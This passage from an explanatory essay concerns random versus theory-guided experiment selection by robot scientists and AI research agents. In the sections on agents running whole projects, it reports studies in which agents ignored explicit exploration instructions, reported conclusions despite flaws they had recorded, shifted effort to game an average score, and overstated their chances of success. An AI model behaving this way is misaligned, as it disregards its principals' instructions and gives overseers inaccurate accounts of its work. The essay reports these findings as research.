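The study is strong evidence against choosing experiments by habit but weaker evidence against choosing them by theory. The students chose reactions to get crystals, not to improve a model, so an agent that looked for informative reactions might have produced a better dataset than both the students' and the random one. The random draws also relied on chemical knowledge, because Jia and colleagues set physical limits on each variable and made values near the published recipe the most likely. Two of them, Schrier and Norquist, later wrote in *Rolling the dice again* that they claimed only that random choice was better than relying on people, not that it was the best way to build a dataset.

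People can also explore too much. Jia and colleagues note that one type of additive for growing protein crystals works 59 percent of the time, but only 36 percent of the entries in a protein database report using it. Protein chemists apparently tried alternatives more often than they should have.

### A robot that paid for its experiments

In *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004), King and colleagues tested a forerunner of Adam on yeast. The robot had to work out which enzyme each of eight genes produces in a pathway that makes three amino acids. For each gene, it had a yeast strain with that gene disabled. The strain could grow only if the robot added a nutrient that made up for the missing enzyme, so each result ruled out some hypotheses.

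In Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, a robot could add one or two of nine nutrients at a time, which gave 45 possible experiments per gene and 360 in all. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days, so the researchers limited the robot to five rounds. The nutrients ranged in price from 10 to 9,375 units.

The robot therefore weighed information against money. According to Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, it estimated the total cost of finishing the job if it ran trial t next, roughly as

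cost(t) ≈ C_t + C̄ [ p(t) J(H₊) + (1 − p(t)) J(H₋) ]

Here C_t is the price of the trial, C̄ is the average price of the other trials, and p(t) is the probability that the yeast grows, which is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that predict growth. H₊ is the set of hypotheses that would remain if the yeast grew, and H₋ is the set that would remain if it did not. J is roughly the entropy of a set in bits, so it estimates how many more trials the robot would need. The robot ran the trial with the lowest estimated total cost.

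Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely. One trial costs 10 and would separate one hypothesis from the other three. Another costs 53 and would split them two against two. If other trials cost 100 on average, the estimates are 129 for the cheap trial and 153 for the even split, so the robot chooses the cheap trial. If other trials cost 500 on average, the estimates are 604 and 553, so it chooses the even split, which gives more information.

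King and colleagues found that this rule cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining trial and about a hundredth as much as choosing trials at random. In a separate test with nine graduate students in biology and computer science, the robot needed about as many rounds as the best student to reach a given accuracy.

The hundredfold saving is weaker evidence for the value of theory than it seems. If a trial costs the sum of its nutrients' prices, a random trial costs about 2,118 units on average. The most expensive nutrient accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that, although only one trial in five uses it. Five random trials would cost about 57 times as much as the five cheapest. Most of the gap between random choice and cheapest-first therefore comes from the price of the trials, and a random generator could narrow it by drawing expensive trials less often. The threefold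 saving over cheapest-first is a better measure of what the robot gained from its hypotheses.

Like ATLAS, the robot had the advantage that the truth was among its hypotheses. Biologists already understood the pathway, and the robot only had to match genes to the steps. For five of the eight genes, it still ended with two to four candidate enzymes because none of its nutrients could distinguish them, so neither its own rule nor random choice could have narrowed the list further.

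### Finding the best recipe or learning the whole map

Most self-driving laboratories look for a good product without mapping how all the alternatives perform. *Towards a fully automated algorithm driven platform for biosystems design* (2019) describes BioAutomata, a robotic system that adjusts genes to make bacteria produce more lycopene, the red pigment in tomatoes. It tested less than 1 percent of the possible variants and beat random screening by 77 percent. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a language model ran a laboratory that makes proteins without living cells, and cut the cost per gram by 40 percent compared with the best earlier result. That figure includes the effects of automation and scale as well as the model's choice of experiments. A comparison with random experiments on the same equipment would separate the effect of the model's choices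 from the rest.

The speed-up from guided search depends heavily on how good a result the researchers require, so the same laboratory could report a large speed-up or a loss. Suppose an agent has thousands of recipes to choose from and any in the top 1 percent will do. It would need 69 random draws for an even chance of finding one, so a guided search that needs 20 experiments is more than three times as fast. If any recipe in the top 10 percent will do, seven random draws give an even chance, and a guided search that spends its first ten experiments building a model is slower.

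Machine-learning researchers have learned to treat random search as a serious competitor to more systematic methods. In 2012 James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed that random search usually tunes a neural network's settings more efficiently than a grid does, because only a few settings matter much. If only one of two settings matters, nine runs on a three-by-three grid test three values of it, while nine random runs test nine. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did at least as well as a leading automated method for designing networks on two standard tests. Both results come from searches for a good setting or design, which a researcher can recognise at once by its score.

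Learning a true model is a different goal from finding the best result. A laboratory that only wants the highest yield can ignore what happens at other temperatures, but an engineer may need to know what happens when the reactor overheats. Experiments that serve one goal can also hinder the other. The students in Jia's laboratory kept to pH 8 because it gave them crystals, which made their dataset poor at predicting which other conditions would produce crystals.

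So a 77 percent gain over random screening is good evidence that guided search finds better products, but almost no evidence that the guided system has a more accurate theory, because a system can find the best recipe while badly mispredicting how most of the others will perform.

### Automated psychologists with human participants

Two automated systems have chosen psychology experiments to run on people in order to learn a theory. One of them, AutoCog (Jagadish and colleagues), has two language-model agents that each defend one theory. Each agent proposes an experiment in which its own theory should do better, along with a way to score the results. Software then simulates both theories and accepts the experiment if 25 participants would be enough to tell the theories apart. All 20 experiments in AutoCog's two discovery runs were chosen this way, so neither run included randomly chosen experiments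 for comparison.

Data from outside the procedure give some idea of how well AutoCog's theories generalize. In the simpler run, participants chose between two products that several experts had rated good or bad. The winning theory holds that people weigh the experts by a distorted version of their stated reliability. Its predictions of how often people would pick each product were off by about 10 percentage points on the system's own ten experiments, but by about 19 points on an older study designed by other researchers. It still beat the best established theory, which was off by about 23 points on the older study. Different participants and measurement noise may explain some of the gap between 10 and 19, but a gap in this direction is what one would expect if the system's own experiments made its theory look more accurate than it is.

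Jagadish and colleagues compared designed and random experiments in simulation, where AutoCog had three attempts to identify each of three known strategies. With either kind of experiment, it always recovered a familiar strategy, in which people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product. When it designed the experiments, AutoCog also recovered the strategy of choosing by the least reliable expert in two of three attempts, and the strategy of repeating the previous choice in all three. With random experiments, it never recovered either of these two strategies.

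Part of this failure probably had another cause. People who repeat their previous choice do so whatever the products are, so random experiments should reveal the habit too. AutoCog also missed the habit in all three attempts when Jagadish and colleagues told the agents to design experiments neutrally instead of defending a theory, although these experiments separated the theories just as well. The agents' ideas about what to look for seem to have mattered more here than which products people saw. The least-reliable-expert strategy is therefore clearer evidence for designed experiments, but two successes against none in three attempts is a very small sample.

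*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* describes a second system, Auto-Psych, which keeps a list of candidate theories, written as programs, and chooses the questions with the highest expected information gain about which theory is right. In one domain, people judged which of two sequences of coin flips looked more random. The system's choices were narrow in one respect, as 453 of its 576 questions used the longest sequences allowed. Because of a template error, participants also saw the questions in order of expected information gain. If they grew tired, the effect of fatigue would be mixed up with the effect of question type, which is the kind of problem that random assignment prevents.

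Auto-Psych's discovery runs had no random arm either, but its researchers used random selection in a later test of the resulting theories. In another domain, people heard one word, such as "glasses", and guessed which of several pictures the speaker meant. After three discovery runs, the researchers ran a preregistered study with 1,108 participants and 312 displays, half chosen by expected information gain and half at random. The table compares how well each run's best theory and the system's best starting theory predicted people's answers. Each score is the new theory's total log-probability minus the starting theory's, so a negative number means the new theory did worse.

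| Discovery run | Gain on displays chosen for information | Gain on random displays |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +142 | +56 |
| Run 2 | +27 | −18 |
| Run 3 | +29 | +32 |

The two halves had almost the same number of answers, so the scores are comparable. A larger gain on the chosen displays is expected, because the system picked them to make the theories disagree. In run 2, the new theory looked better than the old one on the chosen displays and worse on the random ones. Neither difference is statistically clear, at 1.3 and 1.6 standard errors from zero, but a researcher who had tested only on chosen displays would have seen only the apparent improvement. The theories from runs 1 and 3 beat the old one on random displays by at least 2.5 standard errors, so choosing experiments by information gain did not prevent the system from finding theories that hold more widely.

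A similar result came from a third domain, in which Auto-Psych chose which answers to reveal from an existing set of 272,700 responses about number patterns. The theory that best fitted the revealed answers was not the one that best predicted answers to questions Auto-Psych had never chosen, although the two were close.

### Agents left to run whole projects

Psychology experiments of this kind have a short list of settings, but an agent doing machine-learning research also has to decide what to study and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one each, and asked the original authors to review what the agents wrote. One question was how to control a language model's personality, and the other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving inputs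 unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 to spend on model calls, plus computing time for experiments. The agents handled nearly all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Agents in pilot runs had settled on an approach too soon, so Kirgis and colleagues told the agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a helper agent judged that they had explored enough. This didn't keep them exploring. The agent on the personality question planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but after five hours it saw some positive results from the first method and dropped the other two. The agent on the tabular question explored into the second day but still settled on its main finding 40 hours early. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software,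 had nearly all the same problems.

These agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned it when the test failed. They therefore ended up with their weakest ideas and presented negative results as findings. Suppose a small test detects a real effect 40 percent of the time. An agent that gives three sound ideas one such test each will reject all three about 22 percent of the time (0.6³). The research agents behaved more like the bandit agent that gives up on the better option after two unlucky trials than like the agent that keeps returning to 62 °C.

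A random reserve would help with only some of these problems. Drawing new ideas at random requires a list of ideas, and nobody had written one. Choosing test cases at random is much easier. One reviewer complained that the personality traits "appear hand-picked". Listing a few hundred traits and drawing the test cases with a random number generator would have answered that complaint. A reviewer of the other paper objected to a sweeping conclusion from a few failed signals. Fixing the tests' low power would have required more data, not random cases.

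Money was not the obstacle either. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, so random experiments would not have displaced anything. But the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, and they might have ignored an instruction to run random experiments too. A reserve that the agent or its helpers can waive may work no better than the 48-hour rule did.

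Two projects are a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have since appeared. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in a much larger sample of 800 runs, in which eight combinations of model and software each attempted 100 research tasks based on published papers in seven fields. An AI judge read each run's code, logs and report and checked for 45 types of failure. It agreed well with human experts on the 50 runs they also labelled.

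In 82.5 percent of the runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and reported the conclusion anyway. It left contradictory evidence unaddressed in 60.8 percent, did not search earlier work thoroughly enough in 54.9 percent, and ran an experiment that did not test the stated hypothesis in 52.5 percent. In one run, an agent was scored on its average across six problems. It wrote in its log that one problem, with a score of −12.1, was lowering the average. After one more failed attempt at that problem, it used the rest of its budget on a problem where it was already ahead, which raised the average by 0.07. Halving the loss on the bad problem would have raised it by about 1.

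Fei and colleagues argue that outside software cannot fix an agent's failure to consider a second hypothesis, because the record contains no second hypothesis to check against. A random experiment partly addresses this, because its result can contradict the first hypothesis before anybody has thought of a second. But agents that write up conclusions they know to be flawed may well also write up conclusions that a random result contradicts. Narrow thinking, thin searches and a lack of scepticism together made up about 7 percent of the failures the judge recorded, while failures to act on self-review and missing baselines made up about 17 percent. These percentages count labels and don't measure how much damage each failure did. Fei and colleagues also trust their labels least in this area, where human experts found it hardest to agree.

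### What a record cannot show without a random arm

Records of successful campaigns, like records of failures, lack a comparison with randomly chosen experiments. Adam's researchers tested 20 hypotheses about which genes produce certain yeast enzymes and, as Craven reports, confirmed 12 that had no earlier evidence. This result doesn't show how many a random choice of experiments would have confirmed with the same number of measurements. Kirgis and colleagues recorded agents settling early, but an agent chose the experiments in every run, so the records can't show whether more varied experiments would have led to better papers. The same is true of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues analysed.

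More records of the same kind will not fill the gap, because they contain nothing about experiments that the agents never ran. Comparing campaigns does not solve the problem either, because agents tend to explore more on some tasks than on others, and the tasks where they explore more may also be easier or harder than the rest.

A direct comparison would randomly assign whole campaigns to run with or without a reserve. If a reserve doubled the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, researchers would need about 80 campaigns in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This is practical when the experiments are computer programs, but very expensive when each campaign takes a laboratory a week.

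Random experiments inside a single campaign cost much less, as the Auto-Psych follow-up shows with its 156 random displays. Those displays can estimate how well the finished theory predicts results across the whole design space, but not what theory the agent would have reached if it had also learned from random experiments along the way, because they were added after Auto-Psych's theories were complete.

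## How to divide the budget between random and hypothesis-driven experiments

None of the agents described so far tackled the same problem with reserves of different sizes, so we can't tell from their records whether 5, 20 or 50 percent is best. Whoever sets up a campaign can still calculate what the agent would probably find with a reserve of a given size, how much the reserve would cost, and when the agent should spend it.

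### How many random experiments a discovery takes

Suppose a feature takes up a share p of the design space. A uniform random experiment misses it with probability 1 − p, and m independent ones all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^m

The peak in Cang's test covered 7 percent of one input's range, and each agent chose 24 conditions. If an agent had chosen two of the 24 at random and the rest had all missed the peak, it would have hit the peak 14 percent of the time. With five random draws it would have hit the peak 30 percent of the time, and with twelve, 58 percent. A 95 percent chance would take 42 random draws, 18 more than the whole budget.

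A 95 percent chance of hitting a region that covers a small fraction p of the space takes about 3/p random draws, whatever the budget. If the region covers a tenth of the space, it takes 29 draws, which is 29 percent of a campaign of 100 experiments but only 3 percent of a campaign of 1,000. It therefore makes more sense to choose the smallest error the agent must not miss and calculate the number of draws from that than to reserve a fixed percentage of the budget. Ten draws give 95 percent assurance only against errors that cover at least 26 percent of the space.

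Independent draws sometimes fall close together, which wastes some of them. An agent can reduce this waste by cutting the range into equal slices and drawing one random point in each (stratified sampling). It could also use an evenly spaced grid with a random starting point. The table gives the chance of hitting a region that covers 7 percent of one variable's range, averaged over the region's possible locations.

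| Experiments | Independent random draws | One random draw per slice | Evenly spaced, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| 12 | 58% | 74% | 84% |
| 24 | 82% | 99% | 100% |

Spreading experiments out makes little difference with two or five of them but helps a lot with a dozen. Fifteen evenly spaced experiments are certain to hit the region. In the temperature example, ten independent draws find the hidden band 40 percent of the time, while one draw in each 10 °C slice finds it 50 percent of the time.

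To space experiments evenly, the agent must know the range and the scale on which to measure gaps. It must also know which variable to spread them along, as with Cang's gap-filling rule. With a Latin hypercube, the agent doesn't have to choose a variable. It divides every variable's range into as many slices as it has experiments and combines slices of different variables at random, so that each slice of each variable gets exactly one experiment. Twelve experiments arranged this way have the same 74 percent chance of hitting a region that covers 7 percent of any one variable's range.

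A grid becomes impractical when there are many variables. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) includes 57 simulated enzyme reactions with seven inputs, and each reaction depends on only some of them. A grid with three values of each input would take 2,187 experiments. Always choosing the point farthest from existing data also works badly in many dimensions, because the farthest points tend to be corners, and a space with ten variables has 1,024 of them. Irrelevant variables don't make random sampling less effective, because the chance of hitting a region depends only on the number of draws and the share p of the space that the region covers. If the yield jumps in a certain temperature band regardless of the other six inputs, that band covers the same share of the seven-variable space as it would if temperature were the only variable.

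Features that depend on several variables are much harder to find. A peak that covers 7 percent of the range of each of two variables takes up 0.49 percent of the space. Twenty-four random draws would have an 11 percent chance of hitting it, and a 95 percent chance would take 610 draws. Random draws can't reliably find such a feature within a reserve of practical size, so an agent needs a theory, or a weaker trace of the feature nearby, to guide its search.

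### When to spend the draws

The simplest schedule gives random experiments a constant share of the budget. Before each experiment, a program decides with a fixed probability, say 10 percent, to draw the experiment at random. This is the ε-greedy rule from bandit theory, and the simulated scientists of Dubova and colleagues followed it after their random start. In a long campaign, the agent keeps running random experiments after they have stopped revealing anything. In a campaign of 24 experiments, the agent has an 8 percent chance of never drawing one at random at that rate.

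A constant share also leaves some random draws until it is too late to use them. In Cang's trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never solved a problem when the strong signal came only in the last three of the 12 rounds. Those rounds held a quarter of the agent's choices, so under a constant share a quarter of the random draws would come too late. An agent that makes five random draws at the start has a 30 percent chance of finding the peak. If it spaces them evenly, only three or four come early enough to be useful, and with three the chance is 20 percent. The agent must also keep enough budget to follow up a discovery.

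Many systems put their unguided experiments first. ATLAS starts with two random reward schedules. Murphy's system runs three initial experiments before 22 guided ones in chemistry tests, two before four guided ones in a test on glucose regulation, and two before eight guided ones on a simulated neuron. Cang recommends spreading early experiments across wide untested gaps and concentrating later ones around anything unusual.

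A random start uses little of the budget, but it fails if it is too small. Three random draws would hit a region covering 7 percent of the design space only 20 percent of the time. It also fails if the agent changes the design space later. If the agent begins to vary the stirring speed halfway through, its opening experiments contain no information about the effect of stirring, and it would need a second random start that covers the new variable.

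A shrinking share of random experiments, as in Auer and colleagues' rule, is a compromise between a constant share and doing all the random experiments at the start. A simple version runs three random experiments first, then chooses experiment k at random with probability 3/k. On average, that gives about nine random experiments in a campaign of 24, 13 in a campaign of 100 and 20 in a campaign of 1,000. In the campaign of 24, about eight of the nine come in the first 18 choices, early enough for the agent to follow up on the results. The schedule is a poor fit for an agent that meets new situations late, because by then it has almost stopped exploring. Restarting the count whenever the agent adds a variable or moves to a new kind of sample would solve this.

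A surprising result is a poor signal to start random experiments, because the agent then knows where to look and should measure near the surprise. Asking a language model for new hypotheses, as Murphy's system does, is also better than drawing at random. And an agent that waits for a surprise won't get one if it never measures near the hidden band.

Stagnation is a better trigger for random experiments, and the Greedy-First algorithm of Bastani and colleagues uses a version of it. Cang's results suggest another rule: choose an experiment at random whenever the rival theories' predictions differ by less than the measurement error for every possible experiment. The predictions of GPT-6.1-Sol's best equations usually differed by less than that, so this rule would have called for random experiments in most rounds. This would have sacrificed little, because another measurement chosen by disagreement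 could barely have told the equations apart.

This trigger fails if the theories keep disagreeing about something unimportant. Limiting the number of consecutive guided experiments would prevent this failure.

An agent that runs random experiments only when its confidence is low can leave them out when they are needed. The system built by Kabra and colleagues refits its leading law to random resamples of its own data. If the law changes little, the system stops trying to distinguish rival laws and chooses experiments to refine the leading one. Kabra and colleagues added the resampling because the data may be biased towards the regions the system has chosen. But a resample contains only existing measurements, so a smooth curve that misses a peak in an unvisited region would still look stable. High confidence of this kind is a reason to choose some experiments at random.

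The reserve can consist of space-filling experiments instead of random ones. This is usually better with one or two variables, as the table shows, but it fails when something repeats at the same interval as the measurements. For example, a laboratory that samples a culture every 24 hours will never see a daily cycle, which sampling at random times would reveal.

### Adding random points to a fit, and learning from them

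The straight-line example shows how much random points improve a theory if the agent simply adds them to its data. The true function is y = x² between −1 and 1, and the agent fits a straight line. Suppose it takes a share r of its 40 measurements at points chosen uniformly at random and splits the rest between the two ends.

The average of x² is 1 at the ends and 1/3 over the random points, so the fitted line settles near y = 1 − 2r/3. The best possible line is y = 1/3. The gap between them is (2/3)(1 − r), and even the best line has a mean squared error of 4/45. The actual squared error is therefore

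4/45 + (4/9)(1 − r)²

| Random share r | Actual squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

A 10 percent reserve reduces the typical miss only from 0.73 to 0.67, because the other 36 measurements still keep the line near 1. Even with half the points drawn at random, the typical miss is 50 percent larger than the best line's 0.30.

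The same four random points are far more useful if the agent examines them separately. The line misses the measurements at the ends by about 0.07, which is less than the measurement error of 0.1, but it typically misses the random ones by 0.67, nearly seven times the measurement error. Comparing the two groups shows that the line works only where the agent chose to measure. If the agent then adds a squared term and refits the same 40 measurements, the typical miss falls to about 0.05. Changing the model improves accuracy about ten times as much as adding the points to the old model's data.

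A 10 percent random share may have failed to rescue the theory-driven agents that Dubova and colleagues simulated partly because those agents never examined their random observations separately, and a surprising one could not lead them to a different kind of theory. This explanation is unproven. The agents' networks were much more flexible than a straight line, so they may simply have needed more random observations. Testing the explanation would require simulated scientists that examine their random observations separately and can rewrite their theories in response.

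Based on the calculation, a real agent could compare each random result with the prediction it recorded beforehand. If the two differ by more than about three times the measurement error, the agent would repeat the experiment to rule out a fault. If the difference persists, it would measure at a few nearby points before writing a new equation. If the theory is correct, only about three in 1,000 random experiments would trigger a repeat, so false alarms would use almost none of the budget.

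### How statisticians randomise robust designs

Statisticians have also worked out how widely to spread experiments when the model may be wrong. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, scores a design by

(1 − ν) × variance + ν × worst-case bias

Box and Draper distinguished the same two kinds of error, but here the bias is the largest that a wrong model could cause. The weight ν ranges from 0, for an experimenter who trusts the model completely, to 1, for one who worries only that the model is wrong. For a straight-line model, as ν increases from 0 to 1, the best design shifts from placing all the experiments at the two ends of the range to spreading them evenly across it.

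In Wiens's example with 40 possible measurement points, spreading the measurements uniformly instead of placing them at the ends raises the variance score from 54 to 80 but cuts the worst-case bias from 20 to 1. Wiens also proves that the same family of designs gives the lowest variance for any chosen limit on bias, and the lowest bias for any chosen limit on variance, so an experimenter can set the limit first and then find the weight by computer.

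The designs between these extremes resemble a random reserve. In 1975 Peter Huber worked out the best way to spread measurements when fitting a straight line to a relationship that may not be quite straight. Wiens (2023), in *Jittering and Clustering*, calculates that when bias and variance count equally and x runs from −1 to 1, the density of measurements at x should be proportional to x² + 0.325. That makes measurements about four times as dense at the ends as in the middle. It is equivalent to drawing 49 percent of the measurements uniformly at random and the rest from a distribution that favours the ends. The uniform part disappears when bias gets less than about 24 percent of the weight.

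The weight ν depends on how wrong the line might be. With 40 measurements and an error of 0.1, counting bias and variance equally is right for an experimenter who suspects that the line is typically off by about 0.011, a ninth of the measurement error. The uniform part disappears only if the experimenter is confident that the line is off by less than about 0.006. Few agents could be that sure of a theory they had just written. So if the model's form is fixed, quite small doubts justify spreading half of the experiments widely.

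These designs assume that the experimenter fits the curve by ordinary least squares, but Hu and Wiens (2026) prove in *Minimax Robust Designs for M-Estimated Models* that, for large samples and with a small adjustment, the same designs are also best for methods that discount outliers.

For any fixed set of measurement points, the true function could behave unusually only at those points, making the fitted curve badly wrong everywhere else. The worst-case error of any fixed design over a continuous range is therefore unlimited. Waite and Woods (2020), in *Minimax efficient random experimental design strategies*, treat the problem as a game against nature and assume that nature doesn't change the true function in response to the experimenter's choice. The experimenter can then avoid this worst case by choosing the points at random.

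Their method starts from the fixed design that would be best if the model were right. It pulls the design's points slightly away from the edges, separates any that coincide, and shifts the whole set by one random amount. In an example with three variables and 12 experiments, the random shift limits the typical error, even in the worst case, to 34 percent above what the best fixed design would have if the model were exactly right. But if the model is right, the random design is only about 70 percent as efficient as the fixed one.

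The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because, as Wiens points out, the disastrous cases it guards against are concentrated on a vanishingly small set of points and are therefore unlikely. The random shifts are also small, at most 0.14 in either direction on a scale from −1 to 1. They protect the fitted curve from an unlucky choice of points, but unlike a random reserve, they do not search the gaps between points for hidden features.

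Waite and Woods also warn against unstructured randomness. They write that drawing each point independently from an ideal spread is "never recommended", because with few experiments the points may not be sufficient to fit the model. They distinguish their method from the much-criticised "random balance" designs of the 1950s, in which experimenters chose the settings of many variables at random. Suppose an agent runs eight experiments on ten variables, each either on or off, and chooses every setting by a coin flip. There is a 30 percent chance that at least two variables always change together or always in opposite directions, in which case the agent could not separate their effects.

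Simulations support this warning. Wiens simulated 1,000 ten-point designs for fitting a straight line. Drawing one point at random from each of ten small intervals gave lower and less variable losses than drawing all ten points independently. In another simulation, independent draws from Huber's ideal spread gave an average loss of 2.72, compared with an ideal of 2.31. A reserve of more than a few experiments should therefore draw a random point from each interval or use a Latin hypercube.

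### Mixing information and coverage in one score

Some recent methods have no separate reserve and instead build variety into the score by which the agent picks every experiment. Tang and colleagues multiply expected information gain by

1 − λ × (mismatch after the experiment) / (mismatch before it)

where the mismatch measures how far the chosen experiments are from resembling the range of interest, and λ sets how much this matters. With λ at 0.5, an experiment that would cut the mismatch by a fifth has its information gain multiplied by 0.6. One that would raise the mismatch by a fifth has its gain multiplied by 0.4, so it needs 1.5 times as much expected information to be chosen.

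This score works when the model assigns at least some expected information gain to the places where its predictions are wrong. It would probably fail on the hidden band, where the expected information gain is close to zero and stays there when multiplied by a number close to 1. Adding a coverage score instead of multiplying by it would avoid this, as would a separate reserve. Tang and colleagues add that the user has to set λ and the other constants by hand, and that changing one property of the design also changes the others.

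Other systems spread their effort among ideas. *Pro² Agent* (2026), a system for machine-learning research, ranks hypotheses by dividing the agent's belief in each by one plus the number of attempts on the same problem. A hypothesis with a belief of 0.6 on a problem the agent has tried three times scores 0.15, so it ranks below one with a belief of 0.2 on an untouched problem. EpiCompass, by Yu and colleagues, favours hypotheses that open a new direction. Both methods can stop an agent from repeating itself, but they choose only among problems and hypotheses that the agent has already thought of.

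Kabra and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence for keeping the random reserve small. Their system samples hypotheses from a small language model, groups them by form, and stops when more samples barely change the mix. It then chooses experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results. In one set of 45 tasks, the system raised or lowered the activity of chosen genes to work out which genes switch others on or off. It recovered the whole network in 31 percent of tasks, compared with 2 percent for random experiments and 4 percent for experiments chosen by uncertainty.

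Some of that difference comes from other parts of the system, such as its memory and how it writes hypotheses. But when Kabra and colleagues stopped the system from choosing experiments by disagreement, performance fell substantially on all three of their problem sets. The harder networks have switches that the agent can detect only by changing several genes together in the right way, so most random experiments reveal little.

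On Kabra and colleagues' enzyme problems, a standard guided method, which calculated information gain over a fixed list of laws, recovered 78 percent of the easy laws, 19 percent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. They suggest that the list did not cover the hard cases. Their own system recovered 56 percent of the easy laws and 43 percent of the hard ones without a random reserve, because its language model could propose laws outside the list. Better hypotheses can therefore replace some random experiments. The experiments were simulated and, as Kabra and colleagues acknowledge, did not fully model laboratory noise, costs or failures.

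### Carrying out the draws

An ordinary random number generator should choose the random experiments, because language models favour round numbers. Asking several models for suggestions may not add much variety. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in two fields of natural science.

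The program that runs the campaign should draw the random experiments before the campaign begins, store them where the agent cannot change them, and release them on schedule. Otherwise the agent may ignore the reserve, as Kirgis and colleagues' agents ignored the 48-hour rule. If the agent can reject a draw that looks pointless, it will reject the experiments that seem uninformative under its theory, such as the one at 105 °C.

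The plan should also state the distribution and scale of each variable, because they determine what the random draws can find, as in the drug-dose example. When nobody knows which of two scales matters, the program can draw half the reserve on each.

Experiments that are too dangerous to run must be excluded before the draw, based on safety limits and not on the agent's opinion of what is interesting. Suppose the reactor in the temperature example is unsafe above 110 °C. The program then draws uniformly from 20 to 110 °C, which raises the chance of hitting the hidden band on each draw from 5 to 5.6 percent. The agent must limit its claims to that range because it has no evidence about higher temperatures. If it can simulate the reaction, it could explore higher temperatures that way, but the results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

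Random experiments can also differ greatly in cost. Suppose half of the possible experiments cost 1 unit and the other half cost 9. Uniform draws would cost 5 units on average, so a reserve of 100 units would buy about 20 experiments, ten of each kind. A common compromise from survey sampling is to draw each experiment with probability inversely proportional to the square root of its cost. Three-quarters of the draws are then cheap, and the same reserve buys about 33 experiments, 25 cheap and eight expensive. To estimate the average error over the whole space, the agent has to give each expensive result three times the weight of a cheap one. If errors vary equally in both groups, this estimate has about 20 percent less variance than one from uniform draws. Skipping the expensive experiments entirely would save more money, but the agent would learn nothing about half of the space.

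### When a reserve should be large, small or zero

A random reserve of about half the experiments suits an agent that has to predict results across the whole space with a model whose form it cannot change. Huber's design points toward a large reserve even when the suspected error in the model is small. The case is stronger when experiments are cheap or the theory rests on little evidence. Chemists who want to predict which of many untested combinations will form crystals are in this position, as Jia and colleagues found when they compared random reactions with their students' choices.

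If the agent can rewrite its theory, a smaller reserve is usually enough, because a few clear contradictions can change the whole model. In the temperature example, the agent could start with 15 of its 100 experiments, running one at a random temperature in each slice of about 6.7 °C. This would find the hidden band about 72 percent of the time, and if the theory is right, the agent's error bars would be at most about 8 percent wider. The other 85 experiments would leave plenty of room to follow up. If the agent also needs an independent check of its finished theory, it should save a few more random experiments for the end.

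When measurements are very noisy, a single random result can't contradict a theory, so the agent has to repeat the experiment at each random point and can test fewer points. Random designs also lose their advantage over fixed ones. *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators* (2023) proves that the best random and fixed designs become the same as the noise grows without limit.

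Reserving no budget for random experiments is sensible in several situations. With one or two variables and a modest budget, evenly spaced experiments search the space better than random ones. If the true explanation is almost certainly on the agent's list, as it was for King's yeast robot, the agent learns faster from experiments that distinguish between the candidates. The same is true when nearly all random experiments are uninformative, as in the harder gene networks. An agent that needs only one good recipe may be able to ignore the rest of the space, unless a much better recipe could be there.

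Random draws also make less sense when the budget is very small, because a 10 percent reserve would then be only two or three experiments. An agent with about 20 experiments would do better to place the first five or six across the widest gaps and use the rest to follow up on the results.

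## How to tell progress from rising confidence

A research agent can improve on every measure it keeps of its own work without learning anything more about the world. In the straight-line example, the true relationship is a parabola, but the agent measures only at the two ends of the range, where a flat line fits perfectly. After 40 measurements, the line predicts a value of 1 at the centre, give or take 0.016. After 160 measurements, the margin is 0.008. The true value at the centre is 0, so the agent has become twice as confident in its prediction without making it any more accurate.

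Scores for choosing among models can mislead in the same way. In Cang's test, the penalty for adding a peak to an equation grew with the number of measurements. That number rose sevenfold during a trial, which added 3 × ln 7, or about 6 points, to the penalty. If no measurement came near the peak, nothing offset the increase, and on the usual interpretation of the score, the odds in favour of the smooth curve rose about 18-fold. Those odds rose even for GPT-6.1-Sol, which barely searched.

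Agreement among rival theories is not a reliable sign of progress either. GPT-6.1-Sol's best equations agreed closely in the region containing the hidden peak. Equations that share an assumption and fit the same data tend to agree whether or not the assumption is true. Cang could measure the failure because the final scoring used 4,096 random test points kept out of the search.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

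Agents can also state how confident they are, but studies from 2026 mostly find that they are overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of completing a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted a 77 percent success rate.

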